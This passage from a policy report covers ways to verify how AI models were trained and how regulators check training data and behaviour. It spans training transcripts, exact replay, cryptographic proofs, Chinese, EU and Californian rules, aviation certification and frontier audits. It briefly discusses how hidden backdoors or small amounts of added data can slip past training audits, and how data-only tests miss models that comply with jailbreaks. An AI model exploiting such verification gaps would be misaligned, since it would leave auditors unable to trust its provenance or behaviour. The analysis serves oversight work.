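5. Retrain the suspicious segments and a few random ones, each from the checkpoint before it, and compare the results with the developer's checkpoints.

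For the last step, let W₀ and W₁ be the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of a segment, and W′ the weights that the verifier reaches from W₀. The error is

e = ‖W′ − W₁‖ / ½( ‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖ )

The value e is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights travelled. The verifier accepts the segment if e is below a set tolerance.

The sampling tests take about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. They require losses for four samples, each the size of 1% of the training data, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of training on the same text. The main experiment trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 segments, so retraining one of them would add about 5.6%.

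The researchers then tried the checks on false transcripts. Using 1% of the data, they could detect segments in which training had skipped even a small share of the declared examples. Undeclared data was harder to find, because a verifier cannot measure m for text it does not have. When the researchers added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and retraining exposed the difference.

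The temporary effect also appeared in Pythia models and was clearer in larger ones, though it weakened towards the end of training. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol misses small additions, so it cannot detect a few copyrighted works or a hidden backdoor. This is a serious gap because a small amount of data can change a model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues gave models unexpected habits by fine-tuning them on datasets of about 150 examples.

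Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that is better at finding additions. At every update, it records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data, and it replays a random sample of updates to check them. If it replays each update with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the chance of detecting at least one false update is about 95% if there are 300 but only 1% if there is one. In tests, the system reliably detected amounts of added data that the 2023 sampling tests missed. It slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%. The fast version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a protected program running on the developer's own computers.

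### Repeating a run on different hardware

Because of hardware nondeterminism, a verifier who retrains a segment will rarely get exactly the same weights. Over a full run, these differences can change which requests a model refuses, as the same-seed reruns of Ai2's model showed. But they stay small over a short segment, so the verifier can allow a tolerance. In *SciCheck* (2026), the verifier repeats segments of its own honest run and sets the tolerance at the largest difference it finds, plus a margin. It randomly selects which of the developer's segments to check only after the developer has committed to the record.

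The checkpoints also have to contain more than weights. To audit the fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights, *ReplayAudit* (2026) saved the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data. Without these, a replay would diverge from the original run even if it used the same data.

If an auditor tolerates any differences between the original training run and a repeat of it, a dishonest developer has some room to cheat. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to remove these differences altogether. In their setting, a client pays a company to train a model and later suspects that something went wrong. An independent auditor then repeats the training, possibly on another type of GPU.

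The company and the auditor both compute with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between processors start in the last digits, so rounding usually erases them. Occasionally, though, the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if the machines rounded to whole numbers, 2.4999 would become 2 and 2.5001 would become 3. The company therefore records which way it rounded whenever a value is close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way where the two disagree.

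This method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, both for an image classifier trained from scratch and for a fine-tuned GPT-2. The auditor needed to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per training step. Training took the company 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the rounding records for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step.

Exact agreement makes disputes easier to settle, because the two sides can compare hashes of their checkpoints instead of the weights. If the final hashes differ, they find the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints that contains it, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. However, the auditor must first repeat the entire run, and Srivastava and colleagues had not adapted the method to training spread across many machines.

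The company Gensyn has since made exact replay possible for a complete pretraining run on 48 GPUs. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. They fixed the order of every sum and derived the data order from the seed, regardless of the number of machines. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 steps on a single ordinary computer and should get the same result to the last bit. No one person is likely to replay them all, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps.

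Training cost about five times as much as it would have with standard optimized software. Partly for this reason, the team used a tenth as much data as Ai2 had used for a comparable OLMo 2 model, and the team's model scored lower on most benchmarks. A commercial developer is unlikely to accept that cost voluntarily. *OVIG* (2026), which compares gradients and tolerates small numerical differences, also describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimized training.

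### Cryptographic proofs of training

Replay requires a developer to show somebody its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. The developer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix the data and weights without revealing them. It then produces a proof that training on the committed data turned one committed set of weights into the next. Other people can check the proof in seconds or less, without repeating the training.

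Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The proof must account for every intermediate value, using a form of exact arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. At this rate, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take roughly one and a half to three days. If proving pretraining also took a thousand times as long as the training itself, a proof of Gensyn's 28-day pretraining run would take about 76 years on the same equipment.

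Some researchers therefore prove narrower claims. *ZKPROV* (2025) offers proof that a model was trained on a particular authenticated dataset, but not that the training computation was correct. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove a large language model's full training, so *zkLLMPoT* proves a test result instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the model gets on it. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds.

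The computation needed for the proof does not grow with the length of training, because the proof covers only the finished model. It could show that the model met a required score on a safety test, but not what data the model was trained on. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a proof as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

### What an assessor can do with a verified transcript

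A verified training transcript establishes how the developer made the model, but not how the model behaves. The assessor no longer has to consider every model that the data could have produced, but still has to test this one, because repeating the training exactly would only reproduce the same weights. Chang and colleagues could have supplied a flawless transcript for each of their 150 safety-trained models, and the models would still have failed on different prompts.

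Donaghy and colleagues accept that their audit does not remove biases, but write that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. This is too optimistic, because an auditor could verify a list of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls and still see no sign of that preference in the numbers.

The transcript is more useful for deciding what to test. Choi and colleagues give the example of text about exploiting software vulnerabilities. An assessor who finds a lot of it can focus on testing hacking skills, and one who finds no safety training can test refusals more closely. If a developer claims to have filtered out dangerous biology, the transcript can confirm when the filtering began, which affects how well the filtering works. It can also rule out large amounts of undisclosed training, such as a long extra stage on unreported material.

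For current assistants, the main gap is reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues say their method does not apply to it, because the developer has to hash the data before training begins, and in reinforcement learning that data includes answers the model writes during training.

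## Laws that inspect training data in China, the European Union and California

Governments have begun to require developers to filter, document or publicly summarize their training data. China limits how much harmful content training data may contain, the European Union has separate rules for a system's data and its performance, and California requires developers to publish a summary of their data. None of these laws requires developers to prove which data they used, either cryptographically or by replaying the training run, so regulators depend on developers' records and on samples of the data.

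### China's limits on harmful data

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, and it supports their official registration. CSET cautions that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce in an industry with fierce competition and frequent new models.

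An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks that apply to both training data and a model's answers. Eight concern "socialist core values". These include terrorism and pornography, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive services such as medical information. A model that meets the standard is therefore politically compliant as well as safe in the ordinary sense. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation of a 2024 draft of a related standard, carries a note that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

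Text or images with any of the first 29 risks count as "illegal and unhealthy". Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an existing dataset, a provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample falls into this category, the provider may not use the source. After collection, the provider must sample the data again and apply the same limit. It must then filter all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers or manual checks.

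Appendix B of the standard describes how an assessor can test the result:

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
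| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The first two tests examine the data, and the other three examine the trained model.

### What a clean sample of 4,000 documents shows

Suppose people check 4,000 documents, chosen at random from a corpus of a billion, and find nothing wrong. If a share b of the corpus is bad, the probability of drawing a completely clean sample is

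(1 − b)^4000

This falls to 5% when b is about 3/4,000, or 0.075%, so the assessor can be 95% confident that no more than 0.075% of the corpus is bad. In a corpus of a billion documents, that still allows up to 750,000 bad ones.

A sample of this size will almost certainly miss a small group of documents. If 150 of the billion documents mattered, the chance of drawing even one would be 0.06%. Ye and colleagues changed models' habits by fine-tuning them on datasets of about 150 examples, although no other data diluted the effect. To show with 95% confidence that a billion documents include fewer than 1,000 bad ones, reviewers would have to check 3 million and find them all clean. At a minute per document, that would take 50,000 hours.

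A corpus can pass the standard's manual test with 160 bad documents in the sample of 4,000, a rate that would mean 40 million in a billion. The software test allows only 2%, and its sample of 100 million documents leaves hardly any sampling error, but the software itself makes errors. The standard does not require the test to use a different classifier from the filter. If a provider used the same one for both, the test would find very little, because the classifier would already have removed nearly everything it could recognize.

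Even if an assessor could read every document and work out the exact share of bad ones, this would not limit how often the model gives bad answers. That rate is

r(f) = average, over the prompts that users send, of the probability that model f gives a risky answer

The training data affects r only through the model f, which also depends on the rest of the training procedure. Chang and colleagues' models failed at different rates even when they had the same recipe and therefore the same share of harmful text in pretraining. The experiments on context confusion showed that even pretraining on no harmful text would not guarantee good behaviour.

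### A data test used as evidence of behaviour

*Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), a companion standard numbered GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day. It covers only data for pretraining and fine-tuning, which, according to its introduction, "directly determines" the quality and safety of what a model generates.

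One of the standard's tests rests on the same assumption. Providers must make it harder for users to induce a model to produce risky content, for example by filtering the training data thoroughly. To check this, the assessor samples the data, using the same sample sizes and pass marks as the main standard, but does not test the model itself. A model that complies with a common jailbreak could therefore pass. Among the 150 safety-trained models, the pretraining data had little effect on which jailbreaks worked, so passing this test is poor evidence that a provider has met the requirement.

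Some of the standard's record-keeping rules would help an auditor more. When a provider fine-tunes a model on text from another AI service, it must record the company, the version and the date. An auditor could use this record to judge the risk of subliminal learning, although the standard does not expressly require the provider to record the instructions given to the model that generated the text.

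Two other checks are optional. One is for poisoned data, which an attacker has planted to damage a model or make it respond wrongly to particular inputs. The other is for fine-tuning data that conflicts with human values, including data generated by another model.

The rules are also awkward to apply to reinforcement learning. GB/T 45654 defines training data as everything that serves directly as input for training, and providers must filter it before use. Read literally, this definition includes the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, so a provider would have to filter them continuously during training.

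### How the main standard tests a model's answers

The main standard, unlike its companion, requires direct tests of the model. The tests must draw on a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks and gains new questions every month. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's own output, before other software blocks or edits it. Providers must also have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after important updates, so the rules treat safety as a property of a particular model.

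A pass mark of 90% still allows a model to fail consistently on some subjects. The bank may contain as few as 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. A random draw of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would then include about 25 on each of these risks. A model could fail all of the roughly 100 questions on four of them and still score 90%. Separate pass marks for each risk would prevent this, but they would require larger samples, because 25 questions give only a rough estimate.

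A provider cannot pass the refusal tests by making a model refuse everything. The questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. If the assessor asks 300 of these questions, the model may refuse at most 15. The model must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions that the assessor expects it to refuse.

### Data and performance in the EU AI Act

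The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act separates duties about data from duties about how a system or model performs:

| Provision | Applies to | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | High-risk systems | Suitable data for training, validation and testing |
| Article 15 | High-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Article 53 | General-purpose models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
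| Article 55 | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Evaluation, including adversarial testing, and measures to reduce the risks |

High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must also look for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. The article is meant to reduce biased and unsafe behaviour, so people might take compliance as evidence that a system is fair.

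Suppose a bank trains two versions of a credit model on the same representative data, with correct labels and equal numbers of men and women. It tests both on 5,000 men and 5,000 women. Each version makes 1,000 errors, so both are 90% accurate. The first makes 500 errors for each group, while the second makes 200 for men and 800 for women. The error rate for women is 10% with the first version and 16% with the second. The bank could meet Article 10 with this dataset and still not know which version it had until it measured errors separately for men and women.

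Article 10 does help with that test, because it applies to test data as well as training data. If the bank had tested only 50 women, it could easily have missed the difference. The test then provides evidence of compliance with Article 15, which requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life and requires the provider to declare its accuracy in the instructions. Article 15 also covers attacks that plant harmful training data. It sets no general pass mark like China's 90%, because a suitable level depends on what the system does.

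Under the Act as adopted, the duties for most high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The duties for general-purpose models began earlier. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, dates the public summary requirement to 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the Commission's AI Office. According to the Act's preamble, it should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights, a purpose that information about data can serve directly.

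The template covers every stage from pretraining to the final alignment of a model with its intended behaviour. But Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes it for accepting broad ranges for the size of the data and for requiring very little information about licensed data. Maynard, who has collected the published summaries into a dataset, also calls the template modest and finds that the summaries show more about the state of the regulation than about the models.

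Few providers complied at first. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported in March that only four had published a summary, all for small or open-source models. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* points out that developers disclosed more about their data until competition and fear of liability made them secretive. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models in August 2026.

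Article 55 requires evidence about the model itself, but only for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per weight per token, which gives about 2.5 × 10²³ for the smaller Olmo 3 model, a fortieth of the threshold. A provider that released a model of this size under a free and open licence would normally be exempt from documenting its evaluation results. It would still have to publish a summary of its training data, so the Act would guarantee the public some information about the data but none about the model's behaviour.

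### California's public summaries

California's Training Data Transparency Act, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data before they offer a system to Californians. The law also covers systems released since 2022 and those that people can use for free. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes its 12 topics:

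- where the data came from or who owns it, how it serves the system's purpose, how many data points there are and of what types
- whether it includes material under copyright or other intellectual property rights, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information or aggregate information about consumers
- how the developer cleaned or processed it, when the developer collected and first used it, and whether the developer used synthetic data

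The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence. It sets no penalties of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

In *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) explain that the law also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune an existing model. Bakman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on questions about animal breeding led to worse answers about the fair treatment of women. If a company fine-tuned a chatbot on the same data, its summary could accurately describe 1,000 synthetic questions and answers about selecting animals by sex, with no personal information. A customer who read that summary would have no reason to expect worse answers about the treatment of women.

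Models that differ only in their training runs would also have the same data summary. A company that trained several such models would publish the same information about its data whether it released the safest one or the one that refused the fewest requests.

Supporters of the law have disagreed about how much the summaries should reveal. The bill's author said consumers could use them to compare systems, decide whether to trust one or guard against its weaknesses. A state Senate analysis went further and linked transparency about data to "addressing hallucinations and other problematic outputs". Both statements appear in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which a non-profit group and 28 scholars and organizations filed to defend the law in court. But the federal judge who first ruled on the law found nothing in it that requires disclosures about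 bias or aims to steer what models produce.

### xAI's challenge in the Ninth Circuit

That ruling came in a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the case in detail. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a short disclosure the next day. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow.

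On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found xAI's trade secret claims too general because the company had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. xAI also argued that the word "dataset" was unclear, but Bernal noted that the company used it throughout its own complaint.

The free-speech claim was harder to settle. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three standards that a court could apply:

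1. Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Few laws survive it.
2. Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech, requires a law to advance a substantial interest directly and to go no further than necessary.
3. A more lenient test applies to some factual and uncontroversial disclosures by businesses. The disclosure must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

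Bernal considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. The evidence was too limited to show whether California had required more than necessary, so Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. That possibility was not enough to block the law in the meantime.

The company also argued that no consumer could usefully evaluate AI models from information about their training datasets. According to PPC Land, the court found that this strained credulity. The argument is too broad, because a consumer who knows that a developer stopped collecting data in 2024 can expect the model to have little information about later events unless it can search for them. But the argument is much stronger for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests.

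xAI then appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its May 2026 brief, the company described California's only stated interest as "consumer curiosity" and called this insufficient, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The state replied in July that the summaries give consumers facts that help them choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

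The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand such information ends. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision and the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so xAI's constitutional claims will remain open whichever way the court rules.

The case could influence what other laws require. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require companies to disclose facts that help people evaluate a product, such as the sources of its training data, and to avoid requiring judgements, such as whether the data may be biased. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks they pose to children, partly because it made companies give opinions about harmful content.

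This gives legislators a reason to prefer disclosures about data, although disclosures about behaviour would often be more useful to someone choosing a safe model. Legislators could compromise by requiring companies to disclose measured results, such as a model's refusal rate on a named public test. Such a result is closer to a fact than a general statement that a model is safe, but companies could still object to the choice of test or its definition of harm.

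### The case for disclosure and Orr's criticism

The Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brief compares California's summaries to the list of ingredients on a food label. Artists may want to know whether a developer paid for its training data, and parents may want to avoid a chatbot whose developer used a dataset known to contain images of child abuse. A financial adviser may need to know whether a model learned from confidential market information. These concerns about the data matter whatever the model does, and a sufficiently detailed disclosure could address them.

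The comparison with an ingredient list works less well for a model's behaviour. An ingredient list helps people with a peanut allergy because doctors know what peanuts do to them. Nobody knows in the same way what each kind of training data does to a model, and the effects can depend on the model and how the developer trains it.

Some of the brief's examples connect training data with performance. A traffic model trained only on weekday journeys will probably make poor predictions for weekends, and a diagnostic model trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. In both examples, the gap in the data is a good reason to test the model on the missing cases. The brief is less convincing when it suggests that disclosure could show whether developers used data linked to "AI psychosis" or suicidal thoughts, or data chosen to prevent them. A high-level summary would rarely be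 that specific, and researchers would still need to test how the finished model responds to a distressed user.

Information about data can also help people interpret such tests. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes another brief, which argues that nobody can assess a model meaningfully without basic facts about its training data. One of its examples is benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in the training data. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 200 questions in a test of 1,000 and gets half of the other 800 right. It will score 60%, although it would score about 50% on new questions. An evaluator who knew which questions overlapped could remove them, but finding them would require much more detail than California makes developers disclose.

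In October 2026, Orr criticized the summaries that companies had published. OpenAI's, for example, mentions public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Copyright holders cannot learn from it whether the company used their work, and readers cannot use it to compare how the data might affect different groups. Orr calls such disclosures "transparency theater," a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. Copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason to be vague.

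Orr argues that accountability requires knowing how and why developers chose the data, as well as what it contains. Large developers run their own web crawlers, for instance, but outsiders do not know how these programs find pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers shows that such choices can favour older English-language pages from well-connected institutions. Developers also tend to write their documentation afterwards, as a tidy sequence of steps, which hides choices that people could have challenged.

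These records would help people dispute a developer's decisions about whose work to use and whose language to leave out. They would be less useful for predicting a model's behaviour, since even Chang and colleagues, who had Ai2's detailed recipes, had to test models to find out how often they failed.

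## Aviation certification and proposals to audit the whole training process

Aviation regulators certify software partly by checking how engineers developed it. The engineers write requirements for each function, trace the design back to those requirements and test the result. A neural network fits this scheme badly, because nobody writes the rules it follows. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapts the scheme to machine learning and calls the result learning assurance, which requires evidence beyond the data. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and copes with new or slightly altered inputs.

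### From the operating domain to the installed model

EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report with a company that develops vision systems for aircraft, sets out the process. In simplified form, it has five steps:

1. Engineers define the conditions in which the model must work, called its operational design domain, and write its requirements.
2. They collect and prepare data that covers this domain.
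3. They choose and control the training method, train the model and verify it.
4. They convert the trained model into a form that runs on the aircraft's hardware, verify it again and integrate it into the larger system.
5. They check the data and the learning process independently, and confirm that the result meets the original requirements.

For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the domain might include ranges of distance, approach angle and daylight. EASA also wants developers to consider properties of the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The data requirements follow from the domain and cover the data's origin, the accuracy of its labels, protection against corruption, and the separation of training data from test data. If the domain includes landings at dusk, an auditor can trace that condition to particular images and check whether there are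 enough of them. This is far more precise than checking whether a dataset is representative in general.

Checking that the data covers the whole operating domain is also difficult. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small cells and counting the data in each. Four conditions with ten ranges each give 10,000 cells, which a developer could fill with images, but twelve such conditions give a trillion, which is too many to fill.

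Even an image in every cell would not show what the model does in those cells, so EASA also wants developers to verify the model across the domain. They need to verify it again after conversion because the aircraft's hardware may round numbers differently or store the weights with fewer digits. Once the system is in use, it has to monitor its own performance and detect inputs from outside the domain. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says all this evidence is collected together because nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process that produced it.

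Even with all this evidence, EASA limits where trained models can be used. Aviation gives each component an assurance level, with A for those whose failure could be catastrophic. The 2024 paper accepts models trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and models that learn from unlabelled data only at level D. EASA explains that it has little operational experience with the guidance so far, and that developers do not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

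### The draft rules in 2026

EASA can already refer to its concept paper in individual certification projects, but the paper is not binding. The agency published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the section of the EU AI Act that contains Articles 10 and 15, on data and performance. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them.

The public could comment until 10 March 2026, according to EASA's list of consultations. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

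EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present.

### What a generalization bound guarantees

A certifier wants to know how a model will perform on inputs that nobody has tested. Learning theory offers a partial answer in the form of generalization bounds, which EASA's concept paper includes among its objectives. A simple one follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. With probability at least 1 − δ,

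R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Here R(f) is model f's true error rate, and R̂(f) is its error rate on n test inputs. The test inputs must be independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive, and the developer must not have used them to train or choose the model.

Suppose the runway detector makes errors on 2% of 10,000 test images, and we accept a 5% chance that the bound fails. Then ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the margin is √(3/20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. We can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 3.2%. With 100,000 images, the margin would shrink to 0.4 points.

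The calculation applies to one model. If the developer trains ten models, tests them all on the same images and releases the best, the bound has to hold for all ten at once, so δ becomes δ/10 and the margin widens to 1.6 points. An assessor who sees only the released model's score will not know to make this correction.

Another version of the bound covers every model that training could return, whatever the seed, which is closer to what a certificate based on data would need:

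R(f) ≤ training error of f + √( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

K is the number of different models the architecture can represent, and n is now the number of training examples. For a network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, K is 2^8000, so ln K is about 5,545. With a million training examples, the margin is 5.3 percentage points. With the same number of examples, the margin for a network with a million such weights is about 167 points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Researchers have derived much tighter bounds for large networks, but an assessor would still have to measure the training error on an actual model, and the bound would still limit only the average error rate.

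A limit on the average error rate does not rule out serious failures. A detector with a true error rate of 3.2% could fail on every approach in some condition that makes up 3% of flights. Failures in rarer conditions are even harder to rule out, just as a sample of documents can easily miss a small group of bad ones. The bound would also have been nearly identical for the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, although some of them had hardly learned to use word order.

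The bound also fails if the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the detector errs on 1% of daylight images and 20% of dusk images. If dusk images make up 5% of the test, the average error is just under 2%. An airline that flies half its approaches at dusk would see errors on 10.5% of images. Every image would still come from inside the approved domain, so a monitor that looks for inputs outside it would not detect the problem. Testing daylight and dusk images separately would reveal the higher error rate at dusk, but only if someone had thought to separate them.

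### Proofs that do not survive retraining

Formal verification can avoid averages by proving something about a particular input. For an image x, a verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

If the verifier finds a proof for an image, no change of up to ε per pixel can alter the network's answer, even if an attacker chooses the change. The network's certified robustness is the share of test images with such a proof.

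Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether this share depends on the random seed. They trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars, changing only the seed within each group. To keep the networks comparable, they stopped each run at a set accuracy. They then used a leading verifier to try to prove each of 100 images robust, with a limit of five minutes per image.

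| Task | Allowed change ε | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 points for digits and 0.198 points for frost, but certified robustness differed by as much as 83 points between digit networks.

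Le and Cao compared this spread with the gains in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement in each paper ranged from 2 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The largest standard deviation for each task exceeded all of these improvements, although for frost the difference from the biggest improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The comparison is loose because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while many of the 11 papers use training designed to make robustness provable, and networks trained that way may vary less between seeds. The verifier also had a time limit, so a missing proof does not mean that the image is vulnerable, and some seeds may have produced networks that are just harder to analyse.

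A developer might respond by training many networks with different seeds and keeping the one with the most proofs. To test whether a seed's advantage holds on other images, Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared the networks' results on each half. For digits, the correlation was at least 0.966, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For frost, it fell as low as 0.311. Chance alone could move a score on 50 images by about 7 points, roughly as much as the frost networks usually differed from one another. The digit results are therefore good evidence of real differences between seeds, but many of the apparent differences in the frost results may be due to the small number of test images.

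A network's proofs apply only to its specific weights, regardless of how the developer chose the network. If the developer retrains on the same images with a new seed, the old proofs no longer apply, and the new network may have far fewer proofs. EASA's concept paper accordingly recommends strict version control, so that developers deploy only the models they have tested and approved.

Proofs can also fail when the hardware changes. Le and Cao cite a benchmark in which rounding errors led verification tools to the wrong verdict in 3% of cases, and a 2025 competition in which the same verification gave different results on different machines. This is another reason to verify a model again after installing it.

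### Audits of frontier developers

No one can write down an operational design domain for a general-purpose assistant the way engineers can for a runway detector. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a broader kind of inspection for the companies that build the most capable models. Independent experts would check a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against regulations, industry best practice and its own policies.

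The proposal gives auditors confidential access to the model's internals, the training process, records of company decisions, staff, and information about how computing power is allocated. How much they see would depend on the audit's scope and the confidence it must provide. For example, an auditor checking whether a company had filtered dangerous biology out of its pretraining data would need the data and the training records, while one checking a claim about refusals would have to test the model. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

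Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Reliable training transcripts would help with part of the problem.

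They also want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Developers adjust models and the software around them so often that some findings could become misleading within days or weeks. Periodic audits would therefore cover things that change slowly, such as company governance. Major releases would trigger new reviews, and automated checks would track the model's behaviour between reviews.

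### State laws on third-party audits

Three US states enacted measures on independent AI audits in 2026. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of the bills, describes them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

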